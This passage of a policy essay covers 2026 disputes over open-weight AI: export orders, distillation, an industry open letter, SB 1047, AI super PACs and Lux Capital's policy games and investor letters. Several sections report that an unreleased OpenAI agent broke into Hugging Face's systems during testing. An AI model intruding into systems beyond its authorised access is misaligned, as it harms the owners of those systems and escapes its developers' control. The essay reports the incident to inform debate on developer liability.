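The rest of the plan would protect open-source developers. Ramaswamy and Perault oppose bans and rules that would amount to bans, such as a law requiring developers to revoke a licence, which an open-source developer can't do. They would also keep the traditional exemption of open-source software from export controls, and would not hold open developers liable for what others do with their models. They argue that law enforcement should instead pursue whoever misuses a model. That works against a company that sells a harmful product in Ohio, but much less well against an anonymous hacker abroad, whose victims might not be compensated.

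### The summer of 2026

Ramaswamy and Perault had been reassured that no one in Congress was calling for a ban on open source. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over hacking concerns. Both models went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. A day after the order, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American ones for about a fifth of the price.

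The order applied to closed models, but it worried supporters of open ones. A week later, Lambert and Xu warned that the government might go on to ban open source, on purpose or by accident. Sakana AI, a Lux company, said that its system Fugu, which coordinates several models, matched Fable and Mythos. R Street Institute reported that Sakana had designed Fugu to get around access restrictions.

Kimi K3 followed in mid-July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Fable 5. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This doesn't require the strong model's weights, so a lab can lose some of its advantage even if its security is perfect. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and likened the practice to theft (The Next Web's *The AI giants just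 broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*). People in Silicon Valley began to argue over outright bans on Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*).

*Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), a commentary, argued that an American ban on using Chinese models would take them away from American researchers but not from attackers elsewhere, because the models would still be on the internet. Its best example involves Hugging Face, a Lux investment. That July, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the company used the Chinese model GLM 5.2 in its defence. Wolfe, who had backed Hugging Face, had warned about China's AI companies.

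### The letter of July 24

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Hugging Face, published an open letter on July 24 urging Washington not to restrict open weights (Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026)). In the letter, which doesn't mention China, they argued that open models let start-ups, hospitals and universities use advanced AI without paying top prices or depending on one supplier. They asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions".

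The signers conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it and can't easily trace modified versions. They replied that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. The argument about defenders is fairly convincing for hacking, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days. It is less convincing for biological weapons, which the letter doesn't discuss, because people can't be protected against them that quickly.

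The signers called distillation a common and legitimate way to improve and test models. They accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" were a problem and wanted narrow legal remedies for it. But they didn't say where legitimate distillation ends, which was the point in dispute between Moonshot and the White House. Anthropic didn't sign, and in its own statement three days later it asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" and said it had never advocated a ban on open weights (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

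By August 3, more than 270 organizations had signed the letter, including General Catalyst, OpenAI and Google, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Several of Lux's portfolio companies also signed, including Hugging Face, Runway and Sakana AI. Lux and Khosla Ventures were not listed, but that doesn't show that they opposed the letter.

### Do holdings predict positions?

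The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* pointed out that both sides of the 2024 dispute had money at stake. On a simple reading of this idea, investors in closed labs will want limits on open models and everyone else will want openness.

Khosla's position matches his financial interest most closely. His firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, when investors valued the company at $1 billion, and by March 2026 they valued it at $780 billion. OpenAI was also more open when he invested, and he made his Manhattan Project argument after it had become less so. But its models had become far more capable in the meantime, which is a legitimate reason to want more secrecy. Hugging Face and Mistral also took positions that match their interests, since both depend on open models and both signed the letter at once. The same is true of Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not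 sign.

OpenAI doesn't fit this pattern. It signed the letter even though it had as much to gain as anyone from a ban on Chinese open models. Days before the letter, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, had warned that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism" (Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Signing committed OpenAI to little, since the letter didn't oblige anyone to release a model, and OpenAI had promised an open-weight model of its own in 2025. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns shares in OpenAI, has opposed limits on open models throughout, and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest backers, organized the letter. Even Khosla fits the pattern less well in 2026, when he responded to Kimi K3 by complaining about immigration policy.

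A better predictor is how a company makes most of its money. Microsoft rents out computers that can run anybody's model, and Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator own stakes in many start-ups that buy AI and want it cheap. But if every financial interest counts, the theory can explain almost anything a firm with varied investments might do. Lux owns part of Hugging Face, which gives it a reason to oppose a ban on Chinese models, and part of Anduril, which benefits when U.S. officials worry about China. Wolfe warned about DeepSeek but didn't call for a ban, which suits both companies. If he had called for one, people would have cited Lux's stake in Anduril as the reason.

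## AI legislation: lobbying, election money and Lux's policy games

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By that summer it covered AI models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, test whether the model could contribute to disasters, for example by helping someone make biological weapons, protect it against theft, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut it down. The bill would not have required them to get a licence.

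Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator attacked the bill, and on July 1 Wiener replied that the two firms were describing it inaccurately. He said start-ups had little to fear because cheaper models were exempt. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) answered in a letter on August 2 that even young start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million, citing the many that had raised more than that from investors. But a company that raises $100 million also pays salaries and trains many models, so it may never spend that much on one.

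The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a large model with at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, whatever the cost. If 10<sup>26</sup> calculations cost $100 million, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million. This is more than most small companies could afford, but the price would fall. The firm counted at least three models already above the lower threshold, from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

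Developers would also have had to describe their models' dangers to the state under penalty of perjury. Wiener said only deliberate lying would count as perjury. Andreessen Horowitz convincingly objected that nobody can state precisely how likely a new model is to cause a disaster, so lawyers would tell executives to list every danger they could think of, and the lists would be useless. The firm cited research on corporate disclosures, which found that beyond a certain point more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by financial analysts.

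The firm objected most fundamentally to regulating developers instead of the people who do harm. It noted that making biological weapons and large-scale hacking are already crimes. But criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and Wiener wanted developers to prevent it.

Andreessen Horowitz also complained that the bill favoured closed models. Wiener had already limited the shutdown rule to copies that the developer controls, which removed the most obvious problem for open weights. But developers of open models would still have had to worry about how other people might modify their models.

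Two weeks after the letter, legislators dropped the perjury penalty and a proposed state agency for frontier models, and exempted fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Vinod Khosla still opposed the bill. Y Combinator had collected signatures from more than a hundred start-up founders, and Khosla said Wiener didn't understand the real dangers of AI. Lux's absence from the two firms' letters doesn't show whether it supported the bill, because Andreessen Horowitz wrote only for itself and Y Combinator's signers were founders.

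Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His main objection was that it covered only the largest models, when small specialized ones could be just as dangerous. The investors had instead complained that it would reach too many companies.

### "Regulate use, not development"

Andreessen Horowitz had also called SB 1047 unconstitutional because it would burden commerce across the country. The firm cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork, in which most justices accepted that a state law can be invalid for this reason. But California won that case, and farmers in other states must still meet its rules to sell pork there. A surer way to stop states from regulating AI is federal preemption, in which a national law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject.

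Andreessen Horowitz wants the national law to "regulate use, not development". Under this rule, someone who used AI to defraud pensioners would face the same punishment as any other fraudster, but the government wouldn't tell the company that built the model how to train or test it. In its 2024 letter, the firm credited this approach with much of America's success in technology, arguing that companies could research and publish freely until they sold something to the public.

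In December 2025 the firm offered Congress a framework based on this rule. It proposed punishing harmful uses of AI, protecting children and requiring developers to publish basic facts about their models. Congress would govern how companies build models, and states would continue to police harmful use within their borders. The disclosure requirement is a small exception to the firm's rule because it applies to developers.

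Preemption would help small companies, which can't afford to follow fifty sets of rules. It would also stop California from setting policy for people who can't vote there. But if Congress overrides the states without passing a serious law of its own, nobody will regulate AI development. This worried both parties enough that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

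The main objection to the firm's rule is that AI can do harm before anyone outside the developer uses it. OpenAI was still testing the agent that broke into Hugging Face, so there was no customer to punish. American hacking law mostly applies to people who break in on purpose, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have intended this. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, which might make developers more careful. But a lawsuit comes after the break-in, and it would be a poor remedy if an agent did something much worse.

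### Leading the Future

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and others launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group favours light AI regulation and a single set of national rules. Fortune (2025) reported that its supporters included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

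The organizers promised more than $100 million. By March 31, 2026, the main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Nearly all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given $12.5 million each.

Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) that the network had announced a total of over $140 million. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, counted $80.8 million across three of the network's super PACs. The rest may have been pledges, or money in the network's advocacy arm, which doesn't have to name its donors.

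None of the five largest donors was a Lux partner. The other donors together had given at most about $440,000 by the end of March, so any gift from Lux by then was small. The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has Anthropic's support. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million, and that the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections. A Lux partner could have given either side a modest sum without appearing in such accounts.

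The two networks fought hardest in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a New York City seat in the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's spending may still have frightened other legislators, which was one of its aims. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 to punish candidates who wanted regulation.

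By October, donors to Leading the Future were losing interest. The network reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, and an aide to Conway said Conway regretted giving anything. The network had also drifted from its purpose, spending $200,000 on a congressman who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Meanwhile, Public First gave another $3 million to a group supporting the congressional campaign of Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

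In November the network lost the close race on which it had spent the most. It had spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that crypto and AI super PACs together won the safe races, but that most of their money in competitive races went to candidates who lost.

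These losses are weaker evidence of anger about AI than they seem, because a bad year for Republicans explains many of them. Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans supported by either AI camp lost, including those backed by the pro-regulation side (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The ballot measures on data centres are better evidence because party loyalty matters less there. Stan reports that voters rejected the data centres in 40 of 41 measures.

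### How Lux's policy games work

Lux puts some effort into Riskgaming, which Danny Crichton designed and launched publicly in April 2024. In a typical session, four to eight people negotiate for several hours. Each plays a character with particular interests, such as a politician who wants to win an election, a chief executive who wants a higher share price, or a journalist who wants attention. Players choose independently, and there is no correct answer.

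A reporter for The Information played the first scenario, about a shipyard, and her account appears in Lux Capital's *Riskgaming*. She played a union president and offered a congressman $2 million to support union jobs. She thought they had a deal until he went into a private meeting with the chief executive she was fighting. He came out promising that he had stood up to powerful interests, and she had to decide whether to believe him.

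In Lux's game about deepfakes (convincing fake recordings made with AI), by contrast, all the players are on the same side. Up to 54 people meet in an imaginary White House centre that protects a presidential election. Lux Capital's *DeepFaked and DeepSixed* lists the roles, which include the CIA director, the ambassador to Russia, television executives and managers at fictional technology companies such as MacroHard and WeTube.

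Each player gets a card with a short biography and some clues. One clue rarely means much by itself, so players walk around comparing theirs. When a few players think they have found a plot, they report it to the centre's director. The game has two scenes, one before election day and one during and after the vote. After each scene, players gain points for real threats and lose points for false alarms.

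Lux first ran the game in January 2024 with TheFuture.us, a policy group. The players included Senate candidates and the officials who run elections in several states. In the game, fake recordings spread widely before anyone could debunk them. Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who helped organize the event, called it "jarring" to see how quickly a few such threats could get out of control, according to The Washington Times (2024).

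About a hundred people played again in New York and Washington just before the 2024 election. The New York group, which had more players from technology and finance, scored 10.5 points, and the Washington group scored 5.5. In Lux Capital's *Introducing our new scenario, DeepFaked and DeepSixed*, Crichton explained that some New York players had connected other people's clues as well as their own. Some Washington players had kept quiet about clues they thought irrelevant, so their group missed threats.

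This is a sensible lesson about sharing intelligence, but the scores barely support it. Each city played only once, so one or two unusually sociable players could have caused the difference in scores. Crichton's other finding, that both groups did better in the second scene, may just mean people had learned the rules.

Crichton wanted private companies to be more involved in election security. He also wanted a reserve of cybersecurity experts who would go mainly to vulnerable counties in swing states. These proposals would strengthen the government's defences without restricting the companies whose models produce deepfakes.

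### A president who replaces the government with AI

Lux's other AI scenario is about the Pentagon. In *No Man's Land*, a comedian named Chuck Branner becomes president after promising to replace every federal employee with AI and then fire himself. Eight players have to run the country's defence in the meantime. Five play the heads of AI companies, and the other three play a defence official, a budget director and a powerful congressional aide. One company sells mainly to the military, and another promotes open-source software.

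Crichton tested the game at Lux's office, then ran it in February 2024 with Michael Bloomberg, who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board. In the game, generals ran start-ups while technology executives negotiated the Pentagon's budget, and each side pointed out the other's mistakes.

Players weigh safety research against faster progress, and open models against proprietary ones. But no one plays a regulator or a safety researcher, so safety depends on executives competing for money. Crichton built the game's venture capital economy after many conversations with Lux's investors and founders, according to Lux Capital's *No Man's Land*. His co-host Laurence Pevsner has said players learn from a Riskgaming session that companies support open source mainly to undercut rivals. That may be true, but players would learn the same lesson from any game whose designer believed it, even if it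 were false.

Lux doesn't mention any law, budget or government decision that resulted from the games in its accounts of them. Any effect is probably on the players, who have included generals, members of Congress and heads of federal agencies. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia played a comedian in the Washington session. Six months later, Crichton asked another player what he remembered, and the man recalled drawing the part of Secretary of State and being embarrassed to outrank Warner.

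### The "third way" podcast

That player was Mike Sexton, who works on AI at Third Way, a centrist Democratic think tank. In July 2025 he was the guest on Lux Capital's *Finding a Third Way on the AI singularity*. He wanted Democrats to avoid both hostility to business and alarm about human extinction. He proposed speeding up AI development, passing narrow laws against existing harms such as deepfake pornography, and using AI to improve public services. He rejected a six-month pause unless China paused too.

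Sexton thought it had been reasonable in 2023 to hold back open models, but developers had since released many and "the apocalypse has not happened". This shows that those models were fairly safe to release. It is much weaker evidence about later, more capable models. He also wanted Congress to leave aside dangers that might arise in five or ten years, but the break-in at Hugging Face came only a year later.

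Crichton agreed with Sexton about open source but saw a conflict with defence, calling open source "anathema to almost all security objectives" that the Pentagon cares about. He said he didn't know how that conflict would end. He took the risk of extinction more seriously than in 2023, when he dismissed AI as supercomputers crunching numbers. He now said that existential risks still existed, and that he understood the worry about superintelligence but didn't deeply believe in it.

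### Wolfe's letters to investors

Josh Wolfe speaks for Lux Capital in his letters to limited partners. In the *Lux Q4 2025 Report*, he criticized people who want to break up concentrations of money and power. He wrote that New York and other states considering moratoriums on new data centres were "writing themselves out of future innovation and economic growth", and listed these proposals alongside California's planned wealth tax and America's barriers to skilled immigrants.

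Wolfe gave the moratoriums one sentence and didn't discuss residents' reasons for wanting them, such as fear of higher electricity bills. He expected class to become the next great political cause and suspected that foreign enemies were encouraging some of the anger. He accepted that AI would displace workers but proposed nothing to help them. He thought new inventions would become cheap enough for everyone, as refrigerators and televisions had.

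Wolfe also called concentration "capitalism's secret success". Shahin Farshchi had told Congress in 2023 that the concentration of computing power in three companies was a serious problem. These positions are compatible if concentration is good when someone invents a product but becomes harmful if it lasts, and Wolfe expected competition to lower prices later. But he no longer seemed worried that a few companies might prevent that competition.

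A few months later, in Lux Capital's *Lux Q1 2026 Report*, Wolfe predicted that the next trillion dollars of value would go to companies that "figure out how not to need" the largest data centres. Lux had backed Flourish, a company started inside the firm, which raised half a billion dollars to build AI that learns continuously and needs far less electricity. A moratorium on data centres might therefore help Flourish, so Wolfe's opposition to moratoriums doesn't simply follow from that investment.

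Wolfe's warnings about AI were financial, and he worried that companies were borrowing and spending too much on it. He did not discuss in either letter whether AI could cause a catastrophe or what rules developers should follow. He did write at length about weapons; Lux has several billion dollars invested in aerospace and defence.

Wolfe didn't mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The subject is close to Lux's business, because Lux has invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons. Wolfe also wants AI small enough to fit in a drone or in a fighter cockpit that "must decide in milliseconds without phoning home". No person could approve each decision at that speed, and Wolfe didn't say which decisions he would leave to a machine.
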